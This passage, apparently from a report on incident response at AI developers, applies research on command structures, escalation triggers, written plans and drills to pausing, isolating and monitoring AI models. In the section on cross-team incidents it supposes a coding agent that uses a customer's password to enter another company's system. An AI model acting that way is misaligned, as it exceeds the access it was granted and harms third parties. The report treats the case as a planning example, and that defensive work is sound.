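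Chang cites a survey of senior users of the system in California, who said that coordination improved because of its preset hierarchy, common terms, expandable structure, written action plan and limit on how many people report to one supervisor. Their answers are opinions about response performance from people who had invested years in the system. Only some of the features involve central command, since a leaderless group could also use common terms and a written plan.

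### Warnings and delay

The 1985 disaster at the Heizel stadium in Brussels illustrates the argument against central command, which failed there. British football fans attacked Italian fans before the European Cup final, and the resulting panic killed 39 people and injured 450. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin examined the police response in a 1993 paper on whether crises centralise decisions. Boin (2008) reprinted the paper in *Crisis Management*.

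The confrontation escalated over about 25 minutes. Several constables and junior officers in that part of the stadium saw how dangerous it had become. Their orders were vague about what to do in such a case, and they could not reach the commander of their section. The chain of command did not allow them to contact anyone higher up, so they took no decisive action while there was still time.

The more supervisors a warning has to pass through, the more likely it is to get lost. If there are *k* supervisors between the observer and the person who decides, and each passes the warning on in time with probability *p*, it arrives in time with probability *pᵏ*. In the 155-person organisation described above, two supervisors stand between the front line and the commander. If we assume, for illustration, that each passes on 70 per cent of warnings in time, 0.7², or 49 per cent, reach the commander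 in time.

Having more observers helps if their warnings travel by separate routes. If two independent warnings each have a 49 per cent chance of arriving, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one will. At Heizel the number of observers made little difference because they all depended on the same section commander. An AI developer would have the same weakness if every alert about a model had to go through one manager in the training team.

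Waiting for a decision has a cost even when the message arrives. Suppose an alert is real with probability *q*, a real incident does harm *H* per minute, approval takes *w* minutes and an unnecessary pause costs *C*. If the person approving always judges correctly and a pause stops all further harm, acting at once is better when

*qHw* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

When the alert has a one in four chance of being real, the engineer should act at once if the harm from a real incident during the wait for approval would be more than three times the loss from a needless pause. She probably can't estimate that harm in the middle of the night. But the company can make approval less necessary by reducing the loss from a pause beforehand, for example by saving the state of a run often enough that it can resume with little lost work.

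### How people behave under threat

Threat may also change how groups think. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that when individuals, groups and organisations are threatened, they take in less information and control moves to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. This helps when the threat is familiar, but it could be disastrous when a new kind of incident looks like an old one. For instance, after three alerts caused by logging errors, an AI company might assume that a fourth has the same cause.

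Staw and colleagues based this argument on earlier studies and collected no new data. After more than four decades of further work, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025) still called for researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. The theory is therefore a reason to watch for narrowed thinking in an emergency, but weak grounds for predicting it in a particular company.

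An experiment in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) partly contradicts the theory. Each of 78 students at a US Navy technical school worked with a partner they believed was senior or junior to them, but who was actually a recording. For each of 25 slides, the student judged which of two chequered patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer and then made a final choice. The slides had no right answer, and the partner usually disagreed. In two of the four conditions, the researchers added stress by telling students that tear gas would enter the room and that only their own score would count for the team.

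| Student's rank relative to partner | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 57% | 41% |
| Senior | 73% | 60% |

Under stress, senior and junior students both gave way more often, by roughly the same amount. If stress centralised authority, the senior students should have become more stubborn. Driskell and Salas concluded that stress made people of both ranks more receptive to others.

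This is only partly encouraging for central command. The partner always gave an answer, but in a real emergency a junior person may say nothing, so a commander who is willing to listen may still hear nothing useful. Driskell and Salas describe an earlier flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take control. The pattern task also had no right answers, so it can't show whether listening improved decisions.

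In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick and Turoff (2009) argue that the crew training used in aviation and the practices of organisations that run dangerous operations reliably can make responses less rigid. For example, the commander in an AI incident could ask for the most junior engineer's reading of the logs before giving an opinion.

### Central authority without central execution

Much of the disagreement about command comes from confusing who holds authority over the response with who chooses and carries out each step. For example, a commander can order that the model lose internet access within five minutes and let the network team choose how. Under central execution, the commander would also choose the method and approve each step.

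't Hart and colleagues found several crises in which formal authority stayed at the top while people at lower levels took action. In the early 1980s, a Dutch police force facing a riot was supposed to request reinforcements through the mayor and the provincial governor, and the Home Office had to be consulted before a final decision. This took too long, so local commanders called other forces directly and obtained formal permission afterwards. In December 1975, the national crisis centre was already dealing with hostages on a train when sympathisers of the hostage-takers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The city's mayor took a prominent role in the consulate crisis, although the official plans gave the lead to national judicial authorities.

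At Heizel, Belgium's interior minister left the decision on whether the match should go ahead to the officials at the stadium, who knew more about the situation, and promised to take responsibility for whatever they decided. The press and parliament criticised him as indifferent. His choice was defensible as a division of labour, but the case shows that leaders find such restraint hard because the public expects to see them take charge.

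A central authority can also become unavailable. American nuclear planners feared that a first strike on Washington would leave nobody able to order a response, so presidents since Eisenhower have authorised some military commanders to launch a counterattack in that event. AI developers face a much milder version of this problem when the only executive allowed to withdraw a model is on a flight. They can mostly solve it by naming two or three deputies in advance, in order of succession.

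These examples show that a crisis does not always centralise decisions, even where that is the official plan. They can't show how often decisions stay decentralised or which arrangement works better, because 't Hart and colleagues chose cases to illustrate their argument. The cases deal with how well the responses worked, but most include no measurements of speed or harm avoided.

An AI developer may benefit from letting any on-call engineer pause a run or cut its network access, while allowing only the commander to resume it. A mistaken pause costs money, but a mistaken restart could repeat the incident, so the decision to restart should be slower and more central. This rule needs care when stopping is itself dangerous, for example if a hospital depends on the model.

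### Command in real emergencies

The best-known defence of the Incident Command System comes from Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, who studied one fire department's use of it in 2001. They asked how such a bureaucratic system could cope with fast-changing emergencies. Chang summarises their conclusion as being that the hierarchy is both flexible and reliable because it can be adjusted. Bigley and Roberts attributed the flexibility to the department's ability to change its structure quickly, its support for improvisation within limits, and its members' work to maintain a shared understanding of the situation.

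This study examined response, but it described only one department and had no comparison group. It can help explain how centralised command might succeed, but not how much faster it made the department. Firefighters also train together and fight fires often, and an AI developer would not gain that practice by copying the department's organisation chart.

Chang examined the system more broadly, analysing two official documents and three online courses and then interviewing 28 people. The official material contained both rigid and flexible elements, and Chang identified nine points at which responders' decisions make the system more rigid or more flexible. Interviewees described some decisions as made centrally and others as made by supervisors at different levels. Responders also differed on how many people a supervisor should oversee. Some followed the general rule, while others judged by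 the complexity of the disaster.

Two AI developers could both truthfully report that they appoint incident commanders, even if one commander approves every step and the other delegates nearly all of them. A yes-or-no question about commanders, like the one implied by the Future of Life Institute's survey, therefore measures a certain kind of readiness but is little help in comparing how centralised the developers' responses would be.

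Results are less favourable for large disasters. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, drew on nine disasters to which the US government had sent urban search and rescue teams. They concluded that the system is a partial solution whose effectiveness depends on the incident and the organisations involved. It works best when responders belong to an existing community, the demands are routine for them, and few new groups and improvised roles appear. They thought the government's attempt to use it for all disaster management would probably fail.

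The contrast between wildfires and Hurricane Katrina fits these conditions. Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* describes a system that succeeded in forest fires but seemingly failed in the response to Katrina. Wildfire crews often work with the same agencies again the following season, whereas Katrina brought together organisations that had rarely worked with each other, on a scale that none of them was used to.

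Moynihan notes that none of the official reviews after Katrina questioned whether centralised command was a sound approach. Perhaps it was, and responders had applied it badly. But if reviewers credit the system for every success and blame its users for every failure, no disaster could show that the system was the wrong choice. A fair test requires deciding beforehand what counts as using it properly.

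In *The Incident Command System: a literature review*, Jensen and Thompson (2016) called research on the system scant, though growing, and found that it suggested the system may be of limited use. Chang's *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) attributes conflicting evaluations to disagreement about what the system is and to differences in the scale of the disasters and in how responders put the system into practice. In *Factors Affecting the Effectiveness of Hospital Incident Command System*, Bahrami, Ardalan and colleagues (2020) reviewed 48 of the 992 articles and documents they identified. Researchers still have no agreed measure of an effective emergency response, so even good studies are hard to combine.

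How well the system works may also depend on the phase of the incident. *Integrating Disaster Response Tools for Clinical Leadership* recommends it for its clear lines of authority and common terms, but warns that its reliance on checklists and tasks can be restrictive in the first phase of a disaster. In that phase, an AI developer may know least about what its model is doing, so the commander might start with only a few instructions, such as cutting outside access and preserving the logs, and add structure as the facts become clearer.

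### What universities add

Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas studied 504 American universities and colleges over four years. Those with centralised decisions about information technology had fewer cybersecurity breaches, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2020).

The researchers had 1,278 yearly observations, an average of about two and a half per institution. They related breaches to each university's earlier characteristics, so that security spending prompted by a breach would not be mistaken for its cause. A confounder such as good general management could still explain part of the association.

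The association was stronger at universities with more varied computer systems and suppliers, and strongest at public universities and those that did a lot of research. A plausible explanation is that varied systems leave more gaps between departments, which common security rules can close. AI developers whose research teams build their own tools may have similar gaps, but they differ from universities in so many ways that the size of the effect won't carry over.

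Scattered IT departments may miss more of their breaches, and central offices may be better at keeping theirs out of public records. These differences could distort the result in either direction.

Liu and colleagues measured incidents, not how long a university took to notice or stop a breach. Their study is the best quantitative evidence here for centralisation, but it supports central standards for preventing incidents much more directly than central command for handling them. A university could have strict common rules for passwords and still let each department lead its own response to a breach.

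A study of disaster preparedness gives a less favourable picture. For *Flooded with Complexity*, Pope (2019) interviewed 14 people at 13 American universities and colleges, then used their answers to design an online survey, which 140 respondents completed. Pope predicted that institutions would be better prepared if they had less centralised decision-making, fewer layers of hierarchy and less red tape, meaning burdensome rules that make an organisation less effective.

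Preparedness had four separate parts: exercises and training, awareness on campus, collaboration with outsiders, and planning. Red tape was associated with less exercise and training. Both managers' freedom over their budgets and coordination through formal roles and networks were associated with more. The other measures of performance did not depend on structure or budgets. Pope's summary does not list centralised decision-making among the supported predictions, and coordination mattered more than the number of layers of hierarchy.

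The survey mainly measured readiness. Pope also asked about outcomes, such as days of cancelled classes and how well respondents thought their institution had performed, but these are rough measures of how well an institution responded. A campus may close for longer because the storm was worse or because its managers were more careful.

The sample also limits the conclusions. More than 3,200 institutions met Pope's criteria, so the 140 responses covered at most about 4 per cent. The mailing list for the first stage of the survey overrepresented large institutions and those at higher risk of natural disasters. Institutions on the list had an average of about 12,700 students, against 4,700 elsewhere. Colleges without an emergency manager were probably harder to reach, and they may have been the least prepared.

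The two university studies are compatible. Central control may prevent breaches by closing gaps between departments but have no noticeable effect on how often a campus practises for a flood. Pope's result on formal coordination is probably more useful to AI developers, because it suggests that clear links between teams can matter without another layer of management.

### An incident that crosses teams

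The conditions that Buck and colleagues identified are hard for an AI developer to meet. For example, a coding agent might use a customer's password to enter another company's system. The security team would want to cancel the password and preserve the evidence. The alignment team, which studies whether models behave as their developers intend, would want to reproduce the behaviour before anyone changes the model. The product team would know which customers would lose service if the agent went offline. These concerns are all reasonable, but acting on them in the wrong order could destroy evidence or prolong the intrusion.

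A single commander could set the order of the response: block the agent's access, save the logs and a copy of the model, tell the affected company, and only then let the researchers reproduce the behaviour in isolation. Blocking access and saving logs can be routine even if the cause is new, but the investigation is unlikely to be, so the researchers need more freedom in how they do it. One of them should be able to reach the commander directly, because a security manager passing on the message may not see why an odd pattern in the model's reasoning is urgent.

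Rivalry between the teams could undermine this arrangement. 't Hart and colleagues describe agencies that treat a crisis as a test of their own importance, and compete afterwards to define what happened because their budgets and reputations depend on it. In an AI company, which team takes charge might depend on whether the event is called a security breach or an alignment failure. A company can avoid some of that argument by appointing a commander from a rota of people trained to run a response, before anyone classifies the incident. It would also have to decide whether product leaders can overrule the commander.

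The teams also need to know each other. A commander who first meets the alignment team during an emergency has authority over people whose terms and working methods are unfamiliar. Buck and colleagues found the system least effective in similar conditions. OpenAI's decision to centralise its response after the Hugging Face intrusion addresses authority, but familiarity between teams takes longer to build.

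A central commander also has no authority outside the company. The developer cannot order a cloud provider or the victim of an intrusion to disconnect a server, and the victim may not trust the developer's account of what its model did. A unified command would be more realistic for such an incident, with each company controlling its own systems and both working from a shared timeline. To form one quickly, the developer needs to know whom to call at the other company, and the person who answers needs the authority to act.

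## Written plans, triggers and drills

A developer can settle many questions of authority before an incident by writing the answers down. Regulators and rating groups give credit for such documents, but this is justified only if organisations with better plans respond better. Researchers have looked for this link in nuclear plants, software companies and coroners' offices, but have seldom timed a response to a real emergency.

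### From trigger to review

An incident procedure begins with an escalation trigger, a condition written down beforehand. When a signal meets that condition, the person in a named role must take a stated step within a set time, and afterwards somebody reviews the result and corrects the procedure. The engineer with the 2:40 alert might have a rule that if a sandboxed run contacts any outside address, the on-call engineer pauses it within ten minutes and phones the incident commander. Only the commander may resume the run, and the team reviews the pause within a week. The engineer would no longer have to judge whether the evidence was good enough or whether her manager would approve, because her colleagues would have settled those questions in advance.

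A plan may never be triggered if nobody foresaw the event. For instance, a trigger that covers only unapproved services might miss a model that sends data out through an approved one. Planners can add a broader trigger, such as any behaviour that the engineer on duty can't explain within half an hour. But broad triggers tend to be vague. With a phrase like "significant risk", the engineer still has to judge what is significant and defend her judgement to the training team.

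Precise triggers cause false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 runs, two of which are reaching outside systems, and it flags both along with 1 per cent of the harmless runs. That makes about ten false alarms and two real ones, so most engineers on the rota will see mainly false alarms and may learn to wait before responding. A company can reduce this problem by choosing a first compulsory step that causes little disruption, such as cutting the run's network connection.

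A plan's usefulness also depends on staff knowing it. Gershon, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *Mass fatality preparedness among medical examiners/coroners in the United States*, surveyed the officials who take charge of the dead after a disaster. Thirty per cent did not know how often their office updated its plan for mass deaths. Only 43 per cent had plans with job action sheets, which list each role's duties.

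Too much discretion can also make a rule ineffective. If staff "may" pause a run "where appropriate", they have the same choice as before and can cite the rule to justify either decision. Alerts do not stop runs by themselves, and an alert at OpenAI in June 2026 did not stop one. Staff do need some discretion, because the planned step may occasionally be dangerous. One compromise is to let them depart from the rule if they tell the commander immediately and record why.

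Incident reviews often fail without anyone noticing. Investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found that other plants had already had similar events, but the lessons had not spread. Yet the industry was filing many reports. According to *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988), American nuclear plants had about 90 unsafe events in 1970 and more than 3,000 a year by the end of the decade, a faster rise than in the number of plants.

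An incident procedure works only if every part of it works, so it can be no more reliable than its least reliable part. If the person on duty knows the plan only half the time, the procedure will work at most half the time, however carefully the lawyers have worded the trigger.

### Plans that nobody could carry out

Some plans fail at nearly every link because organisations wrote them mainly for outsiders. The sociologist Lee Clarke called these "fantasy documents" in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. Guillén (2001) explains in a review that organisations that could cause or face a huge disaster have to show that they can cope with one, even when almost everyone involved knows that they can't. Managers make such a plan look credible by treating the rare disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Electrical utilities, for example, regularly repair storm damage, and they based their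 plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters.

Clarke's best-documented case is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska just after midnight on 24 March 1989. The immediate response was the job of Alyeska, the company through which seven oil companies owned and operated the Alaska pipeline. Clarke did ten days of fieldwork in Alaska that July and then examined Alyeska's contingency plan in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*. The plan was 248 pages long. Perhaps two-thirds of it was maps and equipment lists, and a scenario for a large spill took up two pages.

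| | Alyeska's scenario for a large spill | The *Exxon Valdez* spill |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 8.4 million gallons | Nearly 11 million gallons |
| Weather | Light winds, seas under five feet | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Floating barriers around the ship | In place within 5 hours | In place after about 35 hours |
| Dispersant, which breaks up oil | Presumably in use within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons on hand; nearly 500,000 needed |
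| Communication | Flawless, with every agency acting on time | Alyeska's president allegedly disbelieved the first call and went back to sleep |
| Result | 5% of the oil stays in the environment | Oil on almost 1,100 miles of shoreline within two weeks |

The only barge that could carry the barriers was due for replacement, and its load was ashore. Reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours.

People in Alaska disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some thought a quick response in the calm weather could have contained the oil, and they blamed officials who would not act on their own initiative. One compared them to an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive to ask what to do. Clarke thought the plan was hopeless for a spill of this size. The stock of dispersant supports Clarke's view, since a crew that followed the plan exactly would still have had less than 1 per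 cent of what it needed.

Clarke did not think greed was a sufficient explanation, because the regulators had accepted the plan too. State officials had insisted, over Alyeska's strong objections, that the plan include the large spill, but then approved a scenario that assumed nearly ideal conditions. The National Response Team's official federal report, *The Exxon Valdez*, concluded that Exxon, Alyeska, the state and the federal government had all been unprepared. Approval was therefore poor evidence of readiness. Anyone could have found the plan's worst fault beforehand by comparing the dispersant in stock with the amount of oil in the scenario.

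The same problem appeared after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010. BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which do not live there, among the sensitive wildlife. According to *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*, by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, the plan did not cover oil reaching the coast or the failure of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well. In an interview with the magazine Grist (2010), Clarke recalled giving a talk on fantasy documents to regulators and oil executives. Afterwards, a man quietly told Clarke that the argument was probably right, but that the industry had to pretend it could do something.

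Clarke does not think all plans are fantasy documents, and told Grist that chemical companies generally plan well and airlines very well. It is less clear whether fantasy documents make things worse or merely fail to help. Guillén, who finds that Clarke wavers between the two views, suspects that they do harm because people who believe in them become less vigilant.

An AI developer could write a fantasy document without meaning to deceive anyone. A plan to withdraw a model whose weights are already public would be a fantasy document, because the company can't recall the copies. A plan to fall back on an older model might be another, if the company no longer has enough free chips to run it. But Clarke's argument is weaker for ordinary rollbacks, which a company can test during a quiet period.

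### Rules that help people do the work

Alyeska's plan was little use to the people who had to carry it out. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) asked what makes a written procedure useful to such people. Some earlier studies had found that employees with more formal rules felt more stressed and powerless, but others had found that the rules made their responsibilities clearer and that they felt less alienated. Adler and Borys argued that researchers had measured how many rules an organisation had and paid too little attention to their type. They distinguished enabling rules, which help people master their tasks, from coercive rules, which managers use to force effort and compliance.

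Adler and Borys took the distinction from the design of machines. By the 1970s, Xerox's photocopiers had become so complicated that people often walked away from a paper jam. Xerox redesigned the machine so that users could see what had gone wrong and clear the jam themselves, instead of trying to build a copier that never jammed. Adler and Borys identified four features that a good procedure shares with such a machine. The examples in the table apply these features to an invented rule on pausing a training run.

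| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Staff can deal with a breakdown themselves | If the usual stop command fails, the engineer may use another method and report the fault |
| Internal transparency | Staff know the reasons for the rule and can see how well it works | The rule explains the danger of outside connections and lists how long earlier pauses took |
| Global transparency | Staff can see how their task fits into the whole | The engineer can see what the security and product teams will do next |
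| Flexibility | Staff can adapt the procedure to the case | A small test run has a shorter restart procedure than a large one |

The flexibility example resembles a case in the paper, in which a company found that engineers under time pressure were secretly skipping steps in its procedure for changing product designs. Some of the steps turned out to be unnecessary for certain changes. The company replaced the single procedure with four and added guidance on choosing between them, so engineers could skip unnecessary steps openly.

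Who writes the rules also matters. At one company with an international quality certificate, engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. The workers thought the managers were out to protect themselves, and secret workarounds were common. At the NUMMI car plant in California, which used Toyota's production methods, workers timed their own tasks and worked out the standard method with their supervisors. NUMMI's procedures were extremely detailed, so detail alone doesn't make a rule coercive.

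Managers can still misuse a well-designed procedure. Adler and Borys describe a system for tracking engineering changes that some managers began using to disparage rival departments, until a senior manager intervened. Managers at an AI developer could misuse an incident log in a similar way. If they use it to count how many expensive false alarms each engineer has acted on, engineers will hesitate to act on the next alarm.

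The theory concerns how employees feel about rules, and Adler and Borys did not measure how fast anyone handled an emergency. They also accept that enabling rules depend on employees sharing the organisation's goals. Where interests conflict, rules may have to constrain people. For example, a rule that only the incident commander may restart a run is partly meant to stop a product manager with a launch date from restarting it.

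### Nuclear plants before and after a new rule

Marcus studied how nuclear plants responded to a rule imposed from outside. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required newly licensed plants to set up a safety group of five full-time engineers who would work at the plant but report to someone off-site who was not responsible for producing power. Marcus and colleagues interviewed 80 safety staff at 13 plants in 1982. They classed five plants as rule-bound because those plants followed the regulator's standard text almost exactly. They classed the other eight as autonomous because they adapted the arrangements to their own circumstances or went beyond the regulator's requirements.

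| Average per plant | Rule-bound | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| All unsafe events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| All unsafe events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Unsafe events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |

The interviews suggest why. At two rule-bound plants, the safety engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held two fingers a quarter of an inch apart to show how many the plant had acted on. Two autonomous plants had voluntarily set up groups with almost the same formal structure, again with five engineers reporting off-site, but staff there respected the engineers' operating experience and promptly carried out their advice.

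But the rule-bound plants already had nearly twice as many unsafe events in 1981, before the new arrangements took effect. That earlier record alone was enough to classify 85 per cent of the plants correctly. Marcus describes a vicious circle in which a plant with a poor record loses its freedom to adapt the rules, and its performance stays poor. Alternatively, following the rules closely may have been mostly a result of existing safety problems.

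Marcus tried to separate these explanations statistically. After allowing for the earlier record and for age, profitability, size and debt in various combinations, he still found 20 to 25 fewer human-error events a year at autonomous plants. The small sample weakens this result, since his fullest analysis estimated seven quantities from only 13 plants. The regulator had also changed its definition of human-error events between the two years, so nobody could check whether the threefold gap already existed in 1981. Total events can be compared across the two years, and they rose by 18 per cent at the rule-bound plants while falling by 8 per cent at the others. That fits his argument, but two years of data from so few plants could easily be misleading.

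All 13 plants had written safety procedures, so the study can't show that a plant would do better without them. It also measured operating errors, not how staff handled emergencies. For AI developers, it is mainly a warning about copying a regulator's template, especially after a bad incident, when the pressure to copy is strongest.

### Approvals in software and plans in cybersecurity

Software research comes closer to measuring response performance. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed several years of surveys of software professionals, which included questions about how long their teams took to restore service after a failure. Teams whose changes needed approval from an outside manager or committee were slower to restore service, and their changes failed about as often as other teams'. *Accelerate* recommends a lighter check, such as review by a colleague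 on the same team.

The 2019 report from DORA, the research programme that grew out of this work, again linked formal outside approval with worse performance and found no sign that such approval made changes safer. Teams whose members clearly understood how to get a change approved performed better, which suggests that the problem is waiting for outsiders more than having an approval process.

These results matter for incidents because fixing one usually means changing the system. A team that needs a committee's permission for routine changes to a service may need the same permission to roll back a harmful model, unless it has an emergency procedure. However, the evidence comes from people describing their own teams. Companies with fragile systems may also add approvals because things keep breaking, much as nuclear plants with poor records followed the regulator's text more closely.

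In cybersecurity, good independent evidence on tested plans is scarce, and the most widely quoted figures come from IBM, which sells incident response services. IBM reported in its 2022 study of data breaches that average breach costs were $2.66 million lower at companies with a response team and a tested plan than at companies with neither. The comparison combines the team with the testing, so it can't show the effect of testing alone. Companies that pay for both probably also have better security in other ways.

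### Training and drills

A survey of coroners' offices gives more detail on practice, though only on readiness. Gershon and colleagues received 122 completed questionnaires from medical examiners, coroners and others in similar roles. They scored each office on a checklist of 19 elements a plan should contain and another of 21 capabilities, such as storing bodies or running a call centre for missing people. Ninety-five per cent said their office had a written plan, but only 9 per cent had all 19 elements. On average, the offices had 68 per cent of the plan elements and 52 per cent of the capabilities. If an AI developer published a similar pair of scores, outsiders would have some idea of how far its planning exceeded its capabilities.

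Offices that trained their staff on the plan tended to score higher on both lists. For the plan itself, the odds of scoring at or above the median were 5.44 times as high with training as without it (95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, 2.10 to 14.11). For capabilities, the odds ratio was 3.86. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.

The figure of 5.44 is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that trained offices were 5.44 times as likely to score well. Suppose 25 per cent of untrained offices had a high score. Their odds would be 0.25/0.75, or one to three. Multiplying by 5.44 gives trained offices odds of about 1.81, which is a probability of 1.81/2.81, or 64 per cent. They would then be about two and a half times as likely to score well as untrained offices. The ends of the interval correspond to 41 and 82 per cent, so the survey is compatible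 with anything from a moderate difference to a very large one.

The link may not be causal either. Gershon and colleagues asked all their questions at one time, so they could not tell whether training improved the plans or offices with good plans were more likely to train people. An energetic chief or a generous county budget could produce both. The figures of 5.44 and 3.86 are also not adjusted for other differences between offices. When the researchers analysed all the factors together, most of the links lost statistical significance, and the one between training and plan scores was borderline.

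Part of the result comes from how the researchers grouped the answers. They counted offices with no plan as untrained, and an office with no plan is bound to score badly on a checklist of what its plan contains. Only about 5 per cent of offices had no plan, so this probably explains a small part of the difference. The sample is a bigger worry, because the least prepared of the 900 to 1,000 or so such offices in the United States may have been the least willing to answer.

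Taking part in drills was also associated with better scores for plans (odds ratio 4.68) and capabilities (odds ratio 3.83). Offices that held drills reported that more of their staff would be willing to come to work in a disaster. That could matter a good deal because most plans rely on the unstated assumption that staff will come, yet nearly a quarter of respondents expected fewer than one in five to do so if the bodies were contaminated with chemical, radioactive or similar material.

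Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on emergency exercises in health services. Participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, and the exercises exposed gaps in plans. There was much less evidence on whether organisations then did better in real emergencies. Confidence is also an unreliable measure, because an easy exercise can raise it without improving anything.

A successful drill is weak evidence of reliability. If a team passes *n* drills in a row, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 95 per cent after one drill and still 26 per cent after ten, assuming the drills are as hard as real incidents. Developers should therefore run drills mainly to find faults, and a drill that goes perfectly may have been too easy. An unannounced drill at 2:40 in the morning would show whether the engineer can find the rule and whether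 the commander answers the phone. It would also produce the timestamps that surveys lack.

### Culture as a rival explanation

Perhaps good organisations write good plans, hold drills and respond well because of their culture, and the plans themselves contribute little. The example of Marcus's safety engineers in the car park fits this view.

In *Organizational culture, social capital, and emergency capacity in primary healthcare institutions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested part of the idea with 983 health workers in four cities in Zhejiang, China. The workers rated their institution's culture on three statements, such as that its members shared a common goal and mission. They also rated the institution's capacity to prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from health emergencies. The correlation between the two ratings was very high, at 0.82.

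The researchers then divided the link between culture and emergency capacity into a direct part and a part that ran through social capital (networks, trust and shared norms). In their model, the direct part meant that an institution rated one standard deviation higher on culture would be rated 0.365 standard deviations higher on emergency capacity, with social capital held constant. The indirect parts added about 0.49, most of it through trust and mutual support.

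These numbers probably exaggerate the importance of culture. The same people rated both culture and emergency capacity on the same five-point scale in one questionnaire, so a worker who liked the institution could easily have given it high marks throughout. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions and that culture may have influenced them. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of questionnaires, because culture and emergency capacity belong to institutions. The researchers distributed 1,100 questionnaires at about 55 per institution, which implies only 20 institutions.

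The study doesn't compare culture with written procedures. Emergency capacity also differed significantly according to whether workers reported a formal system for assessing risks, and whether they reported one for holding people accountable in emergencies, but the main model includes neither system. One of the study's measures of shared norms was whether the institution had a comprehensive system for managing volunteers, which seems very much like a procedure.

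Culture and written procedures are hard to separate because each can produce the other. Clarke says airlines plan well because pilots and others can report risks anonymously, without fear of reprisals. That is a formal arrangement, but it also gets people used to speaking up. An AI developer could similarly put in writing that nobody will suffer for pausing a run in good faith, though staff would only find out whether the promise was true once an engineer had paused one.

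A large developer could separate the two experimentally by giving a new pause procedure to a randomly chosen half of its on-call teams and comparing how quickly both halves handled the same surprise drill. Random choice would spread differences in culture across the two groups. Gershon and colleagues called for a similar experiment with training, in which offices still waiting to be trained would serve as the comparison group.

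### Which features matter most

The evidence is strongest for procedures that the people using them can adapt and whose reasons they understand. Marcus's nuclear plants and the factories in Adler and Borys both support this, although neither study timed an emergency. The evidence for practice is the next strongest. Practice is fairly consistently linked with readiness, but the link could easily have other causes.

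The software surveys, which at least included questions about recovery times, support authority to act without outside approval. Support for fixed triggers comes mostly from reasoning and from cases like the *Exxon Valdez*, since none of these studies compared precise triggers with vague ones. Fixed triggers are still worth having, because without one an engineer has to persuade others before she can act.

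In the coroners' survey, more complete plans were also associated with greater capabilities (odds ratio 3.44), one of the few associations that held when all the factors were analysed together. But completeness there meant including specific contents, such as who is in command and how to activate the plan, rather than length. Alyeska's plan ran to 248 pages, yet the company had not secured enough dispersant. An assessor with one hour at an AI developer would probably learn more by asking the engineer on call that night to explain the pause rule, and then to carry it out on a test run, than by reading the plan.

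## Organisational size

A large AI developer can keep several people on call overnight, which may be the simplest reason to expect it to handle incidents better than a small one. But it also has more models to monitor and more managers to consult. Surveys of businesses facing disasters show fairly consistently that larger organisations prepare more, though there is much less evidence that they respond better.

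### Night cover, layers and divided ownership

Round-the-clock cover costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one qualified person on duty at all times takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Five people are a quarter of a 20-person start-up but only 0.25 per cent of a company with 2,000 staff. Specialists, such as a forensic investigator or a lawyer who knows the reporting deadlines, are also relatively more expensive for a small developer, which would have little work for them in most weeks. Larger companies are also more likely to be legally required to prepare for incidents.

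Small companies often have little slack. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Small Business Resilience*, 45 per cent of small business leaders said a disaster or major disruption had already hurt their company, and 53 per cent of those said it took more than three months to resume normal operations. Yet about a third of leaders said they could keep paying employees for only weeks.

A bigger response team can also get to alerts sooner, even if each person's workload stays the same. Suppose each responder gets an average of two alerts an hour, at random times, and an alert takes 20 minutes on average to check. If checking times also vary randomly, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 40 minutes before a single responder looks at an alert. Two responders who share their alerts would reduce the wait to 16 minutes, and four would reduce it to 6, because it is less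 likely that all of them are busy at once.

This works only if any responder can take any alert. Large companies tend to divide their systems among teams. If each of the four responders is allowed to handle only one team's models, the average wait goes back to 40 minutes. An alert that seems to belong to two teams may wait even longer, because each team can reasonably assume the other is handling it.

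Larger organisations also have more layers of management, though the number grows slowly with size. The 155-person organisation in the earlier example could grow to 3,905 people by adding only two levels. But a warning from the front line would then pass through four supervisors instead of two, and the share of warnings arriving in time would fall from 49 to 24 per cent. The extra layers do harm mainly when authority stays at the top.

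### Businesses that face disasters

The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware has done much of the research on size. *Businesses and Disasters* (1999) summarises five large mail surveys the center had conducted since 1993, covering 5,000 private firms in Memphis, Des Moines, Los Angeles, Santa Cruz County and southern Dade County, Florida.

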